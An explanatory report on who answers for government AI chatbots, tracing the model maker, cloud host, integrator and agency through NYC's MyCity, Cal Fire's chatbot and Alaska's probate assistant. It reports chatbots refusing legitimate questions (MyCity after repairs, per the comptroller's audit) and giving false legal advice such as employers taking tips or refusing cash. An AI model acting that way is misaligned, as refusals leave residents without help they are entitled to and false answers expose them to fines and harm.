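# Who answers for a government AI assistant: model maker, cloud host, integrator and agency

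## The layers of a government assistant and who controls each

A government AI assistant is a chatbot that a public body offers, usually on its own website, to answer questions about matters such as permits, taxes, benefits or court forms. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Few organisations have the data, specialist staff and computing power to train a leading model, as Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. An agency therefore normally buys access to a model that one company built and that often runs on another company's servers.

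Four parties help provide each answer. The model maker trains the language model and decides its built-in behaviour. The cloud host runs the model on its servers and sells access to it, often adding its own filters and logs. The integrator turns the general model into a particular assistant by writing its instructions, connecting it to documents and setting its filters. The agency offers the assistant under its own name.

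One organisation may fill several of these roles. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to build a dataset of about 9,700 organisations and their dealings with one another. They note that a cloud provider may also train models and distribute finished applications. The integrator may be a city's own IT staff or a contractor. Legal texts divide the roles differently. European Union law refers to a provider and a deployer. A US federal draft clause of June 2026 has four roles and assigns system prompts, document sources and guardrails to the integrator, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

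An agency's share of responsibility depends on what it buys. Microsoft distinguishes three kinds of purchase: a finished application, a hosted platform on which the customer builds its own application, and bare computing capacity on which the customer runs everything. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), assigns accountability for each piece of text that goes into the model under each arrangement. The developer of a finished application is accountable for both its standing instructions and the documents it draws on. On a hosted platform, the customer is accountable for the instructions and shares responsibility for the documents. On bare infrastructure, the customer is accountable for both. The model maker remains accountable for the model's built-in safety instructions in all three cases.

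Microsoft advises customers to start with finished applications because these require the least responsibility and expertise from the buyer. But when an agency uses a finished application, the vendor writes the instructions that shape what residents read, and the agency may never see them.

### One question, step by step

In an invented city, anyone who renews a food-stall permit within 14 days of its expiry pays no fine. After that, the fine is $80. Parking permits carry no late fine. A stallholder whose permit expired ten days ago asks the city's assistant, "Is there a fine for renewing my permit late?"

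The question first passes through an input filter. This is a guardrail, a check outside the model that can block, change or redirect text. On Microsoft's platform, separate classification models check both the user's question and the finished answer. The host normally supplies the default settings and the integrator adjusts them, within limits. Microsoft requires an account with owner-level rights to change guardrails. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control of the filters, and Microsoft does not currently open that status to new customers. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a comparable filter that stops a flagged question from reaching the model and sends the user a short rejection notice instead. IBM's filter detects harmful content in English only, which matters to a city whose residents write in several languages. The resident sees a filter only when it blocks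 something, and the stallholder's question goes through.

The software then adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. These might be to discuss only city services, keep answers short and rely on the documents supplied. The integrator writes this text and can change it at any time. Residents normally cannot see it, but the agency can if its own staff wrote it or its contract gives it access. The model maker often cannot see it either. Microsoft, for example, states that prompts and answers on the models it sells directly are not available to OpenAI or the other companies that made those models.

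The next layer is retrieval, a search of the city's documents for passages relevant to the question. The model may not have learned this year's fee schedule in training, so the software looks it up. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of the kind companies now use. It cuts documents into short passages, indexes them, finds those most similar to the question, reorders them with a second model and gives the top few to the language model. The agency writes the pages, while the integrator decides how the software cuts them up, how it searches and how many passages go forward. The resident sees at most a few links under the answer.

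The model receives the instructions, the passages and the question, and produces an answer. Its maker shaped its behavior in training, including how closely it keeps to a passage and how readily it answers "I don't know". The integrator cannot edit that behavior directly, but it can choose a different model, change the instructions or, where the host offers the service, train the model further on examples the integrator supplies. The host runs the model and can see traffic only as its terms allow.

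An output filter then checks the draft answer. IBM's filter replaces flagged passages with a notice that it has removed potentially harmful text. Whoever controls the input filter also controls this one, but its mistakes are harder to notice because a resident cannot compare the answer with the draft.

The remaining text appears on the page, perhaps with links and a warning that answers may be wrong. The agency usually controls this page or can instruct the contractor that does. This is the only step the resident sees in full.

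The last element is the log, which may not exist. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, does not log full requests and responses until the customer turns logging on, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The logs are then stored in the customer's own account, so whoever holds that account, possibly the contractor, holds the evidence. Such a log covers the call to the model, but it may not show which passages the search passed over before the call or what a separate filter removed afterwards.

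Cloud hosts also do some monitoring, but they look for abuse. Microsoft runs automated checks, and authorised employees may read prompts and answers that those checks flag or that belong to a suspicious pattern. A polite but wrong answer about a permit fine shows no sign of abuse, so someone on the customer's side has to look for such errors.

### Five causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose the assistant tells a stallholder that there is no fine for late renewal. The stallholder waits until the end of the month and is fined $80. At least five different faults could have caused the wrong answer.

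The page may have been out of date. The city introduced the fine in January and changed the fee schedule, but an older page still listed late renewal as free. The search found the old page, and the model reproduced its content accurately.

The search may also have missed the right page. Leung and colleagues report an example in which their system was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search ranked it too low to use. The same could happen to a fee schedule that says "this permit" under a heading that the software has cut off. The model would then have passages about renewal that never mention a fine, and might answer that there isn't one. The system made this kind of mistake in another of their examples, answering that a company had not raised money in December 2018 when the documents did not say whether it had.

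A third possible cause is the system prompt. If the integrator told the model to answer at once and avoid follow-up questions, the assistant had no good way to find out which permit the stallholder meant. It answered as if the question were about parking, for which "no fine" is correct.

The model may also have misread a good passage. The page said that renewal is free for 14 days and costs $80 extra afterwards, but the answer gave only the first half. Leung and colleagues distinguish misinterpreting a passage from giving an answer that is correct but omits a critical detail, though the distinction makes no practical difference to the stallholder.

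Finally, the model may have written a correct answer that the output filter then changed. In that case, the draft also warned that after day 14 the city imposes an $80 fine and may seize the stall, but the filter classified that sentence as a threat and removed it. IBM's filter would at least leave a notice in its place, whereas a filter that deletes silently would leave a false answer with no sign that anything was missing.

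| Cause | Who could detect it | Who could repair it | Log needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | Agency | Agency, with the integrator refreshing the index | Passages used, with page address and version date |
| Retrieval miss | Integrator | Integrator | Search terms, passages found, passages passed on |
| Prompt discourages clarifying questions | Integrator; agency if it can read the prompt | Integrator | System prompt in force that day, full conversation |
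| Misreading by the model | Integrator or agency, by comparing answer and passage | Model maker; integrator by changing model or instructions | Exact text sent to the model, raw answer, model version |
| Filter removed the caveat | Whoever runs the filter, host or integrator | The same party, within the host's limits | Answer before and after filtering, filter settings |

The saved question and final answer alone would not show which of these rows an error came from. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of how to trace errors in retrieval systems, describes a fuller record: the question, every search the system ran, the evidence each search returned, the final answer and a correct reference answer. This is enough to restart the process partway through. The study plants known faults in its tests, for instance by emptying the search results or adding outdated evidence. An investigator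 of the permit answer could do the reverse and supply the current fee schedule by hand. If the model then answers correctly, the fault probably lay in an earlier step. One rerun proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same text, but ten or twenty would be informative.

The reference answer to a question about city fines has to come from the city. This is most awkward for the outdated page, because the log shows that the search found a relevant page and that the answer matches it, so the failure looks like a success. Researchers also disagree on how to classify this failure. *When Failures Propagate* counts stale evidence as a retrieval failure, which would send the complaint to the integrator. Leung and colleagues leave faults in the documents out of their classification. Neither scheme identifies the official who should have taken the old page down. A better record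 would be the chain of entries that Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) propose in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which runs from the source data through retrieval and inference to the eventual effect.

The five causes can also combine. Leung and colleagues found that early errors tend to cause later ones, so a log may show two or three causes without making clear which mattered most.

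### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, when the people involved were mostly the staff of one organisation and its component suppliers. Cobbe and colleagues argue that cloud services have changed the problem. Each company now keeps control of its own component and runs it as a service for the next, so typically no one controls the whole system. Each also has limited knowledge of parties even one or two steps away, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". A customer who notices something odd may struggle to work out where in the chain it began.

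The permit case shows how easily each party can end up with only some of the facts, even when nobody hides anything. The model maker cannot see the conversation, and the host has no reason to know the city's fee schedule. The integrator has both the schedule and the old page but may not know which is in force. The agency knows the rule but may not have the log.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that suppliers keep knowledge of some risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality, and that other risks arise only when the parts interact. For example, a prompt that demands short answers, a search that misses one page in fifty and a model that tends to treat missing information as a "no" might each pass its own test, but together they can lead the assistant to tell a stallholder, wrongly, that there is no fine.

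CoSAI recommends naming exactly one accountable party for each component. Without that, according to its framework, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to the customer, and the application team cites the limits of the model. The rule would work well enough for a filter or a system prompt, but it helps less with a failure that no single component caused. CoSAI also departs from the rule where a government assistant most needs it, by marking retrieved documents on a hosted platform as "Shared" in its table.

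*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* instead proposes that the organisation using the system remain primarily responsible, and that its suppliers answer according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This seems fairer to an agency that bought a faulty part. It is also harder to apply, because someone must first establish what each supplier knew, and suppliers tend to withhold that information.

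### Explaining, repairing and paying

To "answer for" an error can mean to explain it, to repair it or to pay for it. Explaining it means telling the stallholder, an auditor or a court how the assistant came to give a false answer. Cobbe and colleagues use "accountability" in roughly this sense, as a relationship in which one party gives an account of its conduct to another that can impose consequences. Repairing it means correcting the stallholder's file and changing the system so that the next person gets a correct answer. Paying for it means bearing the $80 and whatever else the delay cost.

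In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a study of AI supply chains, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Their list doesn't include explanation, and a harm can be remedied without one. The city could cancel the fine the same afternoon without knowing which of the five faults caused it, and the integrator could fix the prompt overnight and never learn that anyone had lost money.

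The technical frameworks don't settle who pays. CoSAI states that its scheme assigns accountability and leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and policy. If those don't cover the loss either, it stays with the person who suffered it, so the stallholder pays the $80 to the city, whose name appeared above the wrong answer. Each deployment below therefore raises three separate questions: who could explain the wrong answers, who had the power and the duty to correct them, and who paid.

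## New York City's MyCity chatbot, 2023 to 2026

On 16 October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, launched a website for business owners that included a chatbot. The NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use in NYC* (2023), presented it as a pilot for the city's first citywide AI chatbot. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a project to put the city's services and benefits on one portal. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* of the launch event, owners would be able to ask the chatbot questions instead of searching through web pages, and the site drew on more than 2,000 of the city's business pages.

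A local law requires New York City's agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use, so the main parties behind the chatbot are easy to identify. The *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024), from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), lists OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model, Microsoft as the cloud supplier and Nuvalence as the vendor that implemented the chatbot. OTI, the city's central technology agency, reported the tool as its own and dated its first use to September 2023. According to the city's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022*, the Department of Small Business Services (SBS) supported the business content while OTI handled the technology purchases.

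Two city offices therefore shared the agency's role, and the integrator's role was also split. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told a council hearing in September 2024 that OTI staff had led the concept and helped build the chatbot alongside outside firms (transcript in citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). He did not tell the council who wrote the system prompt or who decided how the software searched the pages.

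### The tests of March 2024

The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, published its tests of the chatbot on 29 March 2024 with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (republished in 2026) describes how reporters typed in questions that a landlord or shop owner might ask and compared the answers with the law. Because the answers varied, they also repeated questions. One reporter got the correct answer about housing vouchers, but ten staff members who each asked the same question all got the wrong one. Questions in other languages produced similar errors.

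The table compares three of the chatbot's wrong answers with the law. The date of the voucher rule comes from Quartz, and the wording of the cash rule comes from the city policy quoted in Entrepreneur's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (2024).

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Law |
|---|---|---|
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though employers can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage |
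| May a business refuse cash? | Yes, no city rule requires businesses to accept it | Since 19 November 2020, stores must accept cash and may not charge more for it |
| Must a landlord accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes. Discrimination by lawful source of income has been illegal since 2008, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |

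Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot herself. It told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that the city had no limits on residential rents. Andrew Rigie, who runs an association of restaurants and bars, told The Markup that a business owner had already alerted him to errors.

The reporters chose their own questions, so their tests can't establish an overall error rate, but they show that the chatbot failed on basic questions of the kind the city had promised it would answer. The ten wrong answers in a row about vouchers are unlikely to be chance, because a chatbot that was right half the time would produce such a run only about once in a thousand attempts.

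### What went wrong with the tips answer

The answer about tips looked well supported. Quartz reported that it cited the city's page on payroll and tip reporting. Futurism's *Fight City Hall* quotes the answer, which combines a correct rule about reporting tips with the false conclusion that an employer may take a share of them.

Retrieval may have failed here. The search found a page on how to report tips, which need not explain who may keep them, so the model may have answered "yes" without a passage on the actual question. Or the search may have found the prohibition and the model overlooked it. The link under the answer doesn't show which happened, because it doesn't reveal everything the software passed to the model. Even if the search missed the right passage, the model drew a conclusion that the reporting rule didn't support. A different model, or a firmer instruction to admit gaps,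 might have avoided that.

The prohibition may also have been missing from the collection. According to its page, the chatbot used information published by SBS, but the cash rule that Entrepreneur quoted comes from the city's consumer and worker protection policies. If the SBS pages did not repeat that rule, no search of them could have found it, and whoever chose the documents would be at fault.

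The chatbot's early improvements probably came from changes to the integrator's prompts and settings rather than from a new model. On 5 April 2024, a week after The Markup's report, Entrepreneur repeated some of The Markup's questions and found that the chatbot now answered several correctly. The city's compliance report lists only "prompt tuning and configuration adjustments" for April and dates the first change of model to May. However, the chatbot's answers varied, so any single correct one could have been luck. It still said stores could refuse cash, and it gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although the wage had risen to $16 that year. The old figure could have come from an outdated page or from the model's training data.

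The city published no logs that outsiders could use to tell which of these explanations is right. Microsoft declined to say what might be causing the errors, according to 21st Century Chronicle.

### The decision to keep it online

Adams responded on 2 April by conceding that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas", but he would not take it down, as Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (2024). He argued that letting users find problems was a normal part of developing new technology and that only fearful people would run away from it. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to the online map service MapQuest, which also made mistakes in its early days before it improved.

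The city originally warned visitors that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", on a page that also described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". After the investigation, the new warning called it "a beta product" whose answers might be "inaccurate or incomplete". The city told users to check the answers against links or the business website, and added: "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that the chatbot answered yes when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

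The new wording left users with more work to do. They could check an answer against a link only if the chatbot provided one, and The Markup had found that it often didn't. Checking the business website meant doing the search that the chatbot was supposed to replace. Whether such a warning protects a city in court is a separate question, but it did not stop the false answers. On 3 April the chatbot told the Associated Press that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could still serve cheese with rat bites.

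The city also argued that a chatbot could handle simple questions that would otherwise go to 311, its telephone information line, and so shorten the wait for people with urgent problems. Fraser told the council that more than 70% of 311 calls require no action from an agency (citymeetings.nyc, *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality*, 2024). The city also saw small business services as a limited area in which to try a chatbot. A spokesperson for OTI told The Markup that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers. Fraser said his staff had looked up every time someone had asked one of the questions in the press reports, and had found few bad answers beyond those already reported.

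That review would be strong evidence if the city had published it. It is also unclear how much the review covered, because the city promised on the chatbot's page to delete data within 30 days, except for questions it reviewed to improve answers or deal with harmful content. If OTI kept that promise, many conversations from the first months would have been deleted before the reporters published.

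Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington said people place a different level of trust in government, so officials should consider what happens to someone who follows the chatbot's advice. Black wanted the chatbot taken down if the city could not run it accurately. SBS commissioner Kevin Kim had set a similarly high standard at a panel in March 2024. He mentioned the Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about refunds and said, "That can't happen to government." Rakesh Malhotra, a co-founder of Nuvalence, told the same panel to "expect some bumps".

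The critics seem to have the stronger argument, mainly because public use is a poor way to find this kind of error. A shop owner who asks whether he may refuse cash usually doesn't know the answer, so he can't tell that the chatbot's reply is false. Much of the published criticism came from people who knew the law or could look it up, such as reporters and housing lawyers. A few SBS employees with a list of common questions could have done the same before launch. Switching the chatbot off would have sent some owners back to waiting on the phone, but the city could have withdrawn it from subjects such as housing and wages while it made repairs. Los Angeles had been more cautious, using chatbots with closely curated content and no large language model.

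### Repairs, an audit and the shutdown

After the prompt changes in April 2024, the city moved the chatbot to GPT-4 Turbo in May and GPT-4o in June. In August it added a system that classified questions and showed the results on a dashboard. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council hearing in September, said that only the week before, people had received inaccurate information about basic matters such as permits. Fraser answered that the newer model and additional safeguards had improved the chatbot, and that it now told users when a question was outside its scope. By then more than 19,000 people had used the chatbot, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot beyond business questions to material from the 311 service.

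The New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* on 30 December 2025. It found that the chatbot now refused many legitimate questions, a different failure from the one journalists had found in their tests. OTI staff had analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it left 23 unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. When the auditors asked about rubbish disposal for a restaurant, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. A small change in word order could also determine whether it gave a parent any information about summer camps.

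Refusals are less dangerous than false legal advice, and they may have been a side effect of the repairs. The Markup observed that the city appeared to have limited the questions the chatbot would take. But the chatbot may answer one wording of a question and refuse another, which the auditors noted is hard on people who write English as a second language. Those refusals also send people back to the phone line, where the chatbot was meant to reduce calls.

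OTI told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate from week to week. The auditors objected that OTI had based this figure only on the question-and-response pairs its system recorded. Of all the questions users asked, the chatbot accurately answered between 84.8% and 92.7% each week in August 2025.

The two offices also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated the answers 70 times, 50 of them negatively. The comptroller reported 71% negative feedback, while OTI put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Fifty out of 2,200 is 2.3%, so both percentages may well describe the same 50 ratings. OTI's percentage includes unrated answers in the total, as if those users were satisfied, and the comptroller's covers only the few answers that were rated. Neither measures accuracy, because a user can be pleased with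 a false answer. Measuring accuracy would have required checking a random sample of answers against the law, and the auditors acknowledged that their own tests did not support general estimates.

The auditors recommended red-teaming, or structured attempts to make a system fail. OTI rejected the recommendation, saying it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had checked for inaccurate answers. More than two years after the chatbot's launch, OTI officials also told the auditors they had no plans to take it out of beta.

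Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams on 1 January 2026. On 28 January, at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) cites his spokesperson as saying that a member of his transition team had seen the press investigation and brought it to him. The city took the chatbot offline within a week. By 4 February, its page carried only a notice that "the Chatbot beta test has ended" and that visitors should go to the city's main website, as reproduced in VICE's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* (2026). The chatbot had apparently not returned by July, when Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) called it "since-abandoned". The shutdown came about 22 months after the first published tests.

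### The contractors and the $600,000

Reports usually put the chatbot's cost at about $600,000, a figure Entrepreneur attributes to the broadcaster ABC. That money paid for building the chatbot's foundations, and The Markup could not establish what it cost to maintain. Mamdani's figure of "around half a million dollars" came without a breakdown. It is therefore unclear how much went to Nuvalence, how much went to Microsoft, and whether either total covers the later upgrades. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation critical of the technology industry, told the council that the financial details of Microsoft's work were unclear.

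The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, on which the city had spent more than $100 million by October 2025. The number of MyCity contracts is uncertain. Officials at a City Council oversight hearing counted 67, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Contract details and spending for MyCity development* (2024). The Council's statement about the hearing, *Chair Jennifer Gutiérrez Leads Key Oversight Hearing on MyCity Portal* (2024), cites records of 97 contracts with 32 vendors. The comptroller later counted more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors, including purchase and delivery orders. New York Focus' *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (2025) reported that the city had chosen the contractors through its least transparent form of procurement.

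This fragmentation was partly deliberate. Officials told the council in March 2025 that they had decided against a single master systems integrator and had spread the work among minority- and women-owned firms, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Contracts and vendors for MyCity portal development* (2025). The policy gave smaller companies a share of the spending and made the city less dependent on one supplier. It also meant that no prime contractor answered for MyCity as a whole, so OTI had to make the parts work together.

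The comptroller's auditors reviewed MyCity contracts and amendments, and their report cites no accuracy standard for the chatbot in any of them. One may still exist, since the audit covered the entire portal and the city has not held a public hearing focused on the chatbot's contract terms. The auditors could measure the chatbot's speed against a city policy requiring simple pages to respond in under three seconds on average, but they had to use a general federal framework for managing AI risk to criticise its inconsistent answers.

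Someone would also have had to enforce a contractual standard. OTI paid another contractor, Innovative Business Concepts, $2.5 million for work that included a roadmap and detailed project plans for MyCity. Despite months of requests, OTI had given the auditors no evidence that the company had delivered them. OTI disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations and said it had held its vendors accountable.

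### Explanation, repair and loss

No party publicly explained why the chatbot gave any particular wrong answer. Fraser blamed an older model in general terms. OTI officials told the auditors that generative AI does not always produce consistent information, which is true of every such system and does not identify a fault in this one. Microsoft declined to answer The Markup's questions about its role. It later told the Associated Press that it was working with city employees to make the answers accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation", without saying what had caused the errors.

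OTI did most of the repair work. In citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), Fraser said that OTI's staff maintained the chatbot while the city paid for the vendor's licences, some of which might include product support. Fraser also told the council that the city recorded questions and answers but nothing that identified the people who asked. This protected users' privacy, but it meant that repairs could help only later users. If OTI found a false answer about tips in its records, it had no way to warn the employer who had received it.

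The city paid to build and fix the chatbot, and neither the audit nor the press coverage mentions any supplier giving a refund or being penalized. Users would have been the first to bear any loss from following the chatbot's advice, such as a restaurant owner's fine for refusing cash, unless the law excused people who relied on an official answer. The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on the false information. SBS received 16 questions or complaints about the business website in 2024, but the city did not publish what they were about.

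## Vendor-built assistants at Cal Fire and the Alaska courts

New York's own staff did much of the work of building and repairing the MyCity chatbot, while California's fire agency and Alaska's court system each relied on an outside firm. Both agencies tested their assistants before release, but Alaska's testing was much more thorough. In California, about five people typed in questions they expected the public to ask. The Alaska project ran at least a year over schedule as its team looked for errors and fixed them.

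### Ask CAL FIRE

The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (Cal Fire) put a chatbot called "Ask CAL FIRE" on its website in May 2025. Citibot, a South Carolina company that sells chatbots to local governments, built it. The California Governor's Office promised "quick, reliable answers" and "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). The chatbot draws on Cal Fire's main website and a second site about preparing for wildfires. According to CBS News' *Cal Fire debuts a new AI tool for Californians seeking wildfire information*, it does not connect users to staff.

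In The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*, Malena Carollo reported the results of tests from May and June 2025. The chatbot correctly listed the active fires and answered basic questions about the agency. But when asked whether the 4,293-acre Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained, it gave a figure of 50% from 10 June as the latest update. That figure was six days old, and the fire was already 85% contained.

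The chatbot's answers also depended on how a question was worded. It answered "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" with a list of supplies. When the question used "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit" instead, it gave only a link to the preparedness site, sometimes with a message that it wasn't sure. Two of those three terms appear on that site. When asked about jobs, the chatbot said Cal Fire had no openings, although the state's job site listed two.

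The most serious gap was that the chatbot could not tell users about evacuation orders for any fire. When asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly said law enforcement and sometimes said it didn't know.

Carollo counted none of the answers as incorrect and treated the old containment figure as a failure to find the newest information. This seems generous, because the answer about jobs was false on the day she asked, and a resident deciding whether to leave home needs the current containment figure.

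Nobody explained these failures in public. If Cal Fire's page showed the newer figure, the software was probably searching an old copy of it. Beagle Plus, a legal information chatbot in British Columbia, checks its source websites for changes every night, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. A nightly check would have cut Cal Fire's delay from six days to one, though even a day is long during a fire. The "go bag" failure looks more like a retrieval miss, which the integrator is responsible for fixing.

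Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, accepted that people could reasonably expect the chatbot to answer questions about evacuations. He said that he and a team of about four had tested it before launch. He asked the public to "be patient" and said the agency was now reading users' questions and correcting the answers. In early May the chatbot could not answer "What can you help me with?", but by mid-June it described the subjects it covered.

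He also suggested that when a fire has no evacuation orders, the chatbot should answer, "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident". That answer is safe only if the software has a complete and current list of orders. If a county's order hasn't reached the list, the chatbot will give this answer to someone who should be leaving. It would be safer for the chatbot to say that it doesn't have access to evacuation orders and to name the office that does. In an undated Instagram post promoting the chatbot, Cal Fire does refer people to their county sheriff and local emergency office for evacuation orders.

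Carollo's article quotes nobody from Citibot. The company's marketing page, *The Resident-First, AI-Powered Government Communications Platform*, promises "No Made-Up Answers" and a system that retrieves only from content the customer has approved. Citibot could keep both promises and still produce every failure Carollo found, because neither an outdated containment figure nor a reply of "I'm not sure" is a made-up answer.

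An assistant that reads a website also depends on whoever runs the website. Palo Alto's CityAssist, another Citibot product, was offline when a reporter for Route Fifty (2026) tried to test it only weeks after its launch. The explanation was "a technical disconnect" between Citibot and Granicus, the city's website provider.

The harshest criticism came from the R Street Institute, a think tank. *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* argues that the agency chose the technology first and then looked for a use, under pressure from a 2023 executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom that told agencies to consider AI pilots. Cal Fire says the chatbot was unrelated to the order. The institute's practical advice is sound whichever account is right. It recommends sending containment figures from field crews straight to the website, connecting the site to the counties' evacuation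 data, and putting the packing list on an ordinary page that experts have checked. A chatbot might still help people who can't read an English website, but it would need the same data.

### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Court System wanted a chatbot to guide people through probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. Relatives often go through it without a lawyer. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that advises courts, provided an initial grant. LawDroid, a company founded by the lawyer Tom Martin, built the chatbot, called the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), using OpenAI's GPT models. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, hoped it would do what the state's family law helpline staff do, at low cost.

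The Alaska courts' chatbot, AVA, was meant to take three months to build. In NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (3 January 2026), NCSC consultant Aubrie Souza said it had already taken "well over a year and three months", and attributed the delay to the care needed to get the answers right. An earlier Thomson Reuters article reported that AVA was in its final testing phase. Court Leader (2026), a website and podcast for court managers, reported that the state released it in January 2026.

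The team found several kinds of error. When asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, which has no law school. Souza said the team had trouble with made-up information like this whichever model it used, even though AVA was supposed to use only its own documents. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a February 2025 webinar adds that AVA sometimes inferred incorrect legal principles. Such errors could be harder to catch than a nonexistent law school. Early versions also offered too much sympathy. Test users said they were tired of hearing that people were sorry for their loss, so the team removed most of the condolences.

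To reduce the errors, Martin limited AVA to the court's probate material. The developers had also turned common questions from official sources into question-and-answer pairs, which they checked for legal accuracy. The Cyberjustice Laboratory says this dramatically reduced invented answers but gives no figures.

The team wrote 91 test questions, put each one to AVA, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then adjusted the system. Martin said that under one setup 20 queries cost about 11 cents, or roughly 50 cents for all 91. The main expense was the staff time spent reading the answers. Jeannie Sato, who directs the court system's access to justice services, told Runyon (2025) that the team was small, with two or three staff attorneys. Runyon's *Chatbots for justice* adds that a first project commonly takes about 30% of each member's time. Sato told NBC News that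 the full test took too long, so the team cut it to 16 questions. These included questions AVA had previously got wrong, complicated questions, and basic questions that users would probably ask often.

The long list in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) has 89 entries, two of which repeat earlier ones exactly. Court Leader says the shorter list has 15 questions, but the version it published has 16. Shortening the list removed some types of question entirely. The short list omits "Can you represent me?", a question about whether taking an uncle's truck is a crime, and the statement "My husband hits me." A re-test with the 16 questions would therefore not show how a new model responds to someone who reports violence at home.

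Neither NBC News nor Court Leader's written summary says who approved the release or gives a pass mark or final score. Marz is the most likely candidate, since she runs the court system's administration and helped lead the project. She had told NBC News that "we need to be 100% accurate", because a family that acted on a wrong answer could suffer serious harm. She also said the team had lowered its original aim because it was not confident a chatbot could match a human helper.

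The court accepted less than 100% accuracy. *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the Alaska Court System's question-and-answer page for users, warns that AVA may make mistakes and asks people to check each answer against the linked court pages. As in New York, users must check the answers themselves, though AVA's answers at least always include links. The court also keeps a transcript of questions and answers, and may invite outside organisations to audit them and publish a report. If it does, outsiders will be able to judge AVA on evidence that New York never released.

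### How an acceptance test works

A buyer runs an acceptance test to decide whether a system is good enough to accept. For a public chatbot, the test starts with real users' questions, which an agency can take from phone records, emails and website searches. The questions should keep people's own wording. Alaska's long list, for example, has separate entries for selling "my mom's house" and "my dead mom's house". A chatbot may find the right page for one wording and miss it for another, as Cal Fire's did with "go bag". Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, told Carollo that the questions should represent the population the agency serves and that members of the public should try the system before launch. A chatbot that offers 70 languages therefore needs testing in more than English.

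The agency should withhold some of the questions from the developer. If the developer sees them all, it can fix the answers to those questions one by one without improving the assistant's other answers.

Subject experts then write reference answers, preferably before they see the chatbot's replies, because missing details are easy to overlook in a fluent reply. A reference answer lists the facts a reply must contain and any statements that would make it dangerous. For probate, a staff attorney can write this once and update it when the law changes. A fire's containment can change within hours, so its reference answer has to be a rule, such as requiring the figure to match the incident page at the time of the test.

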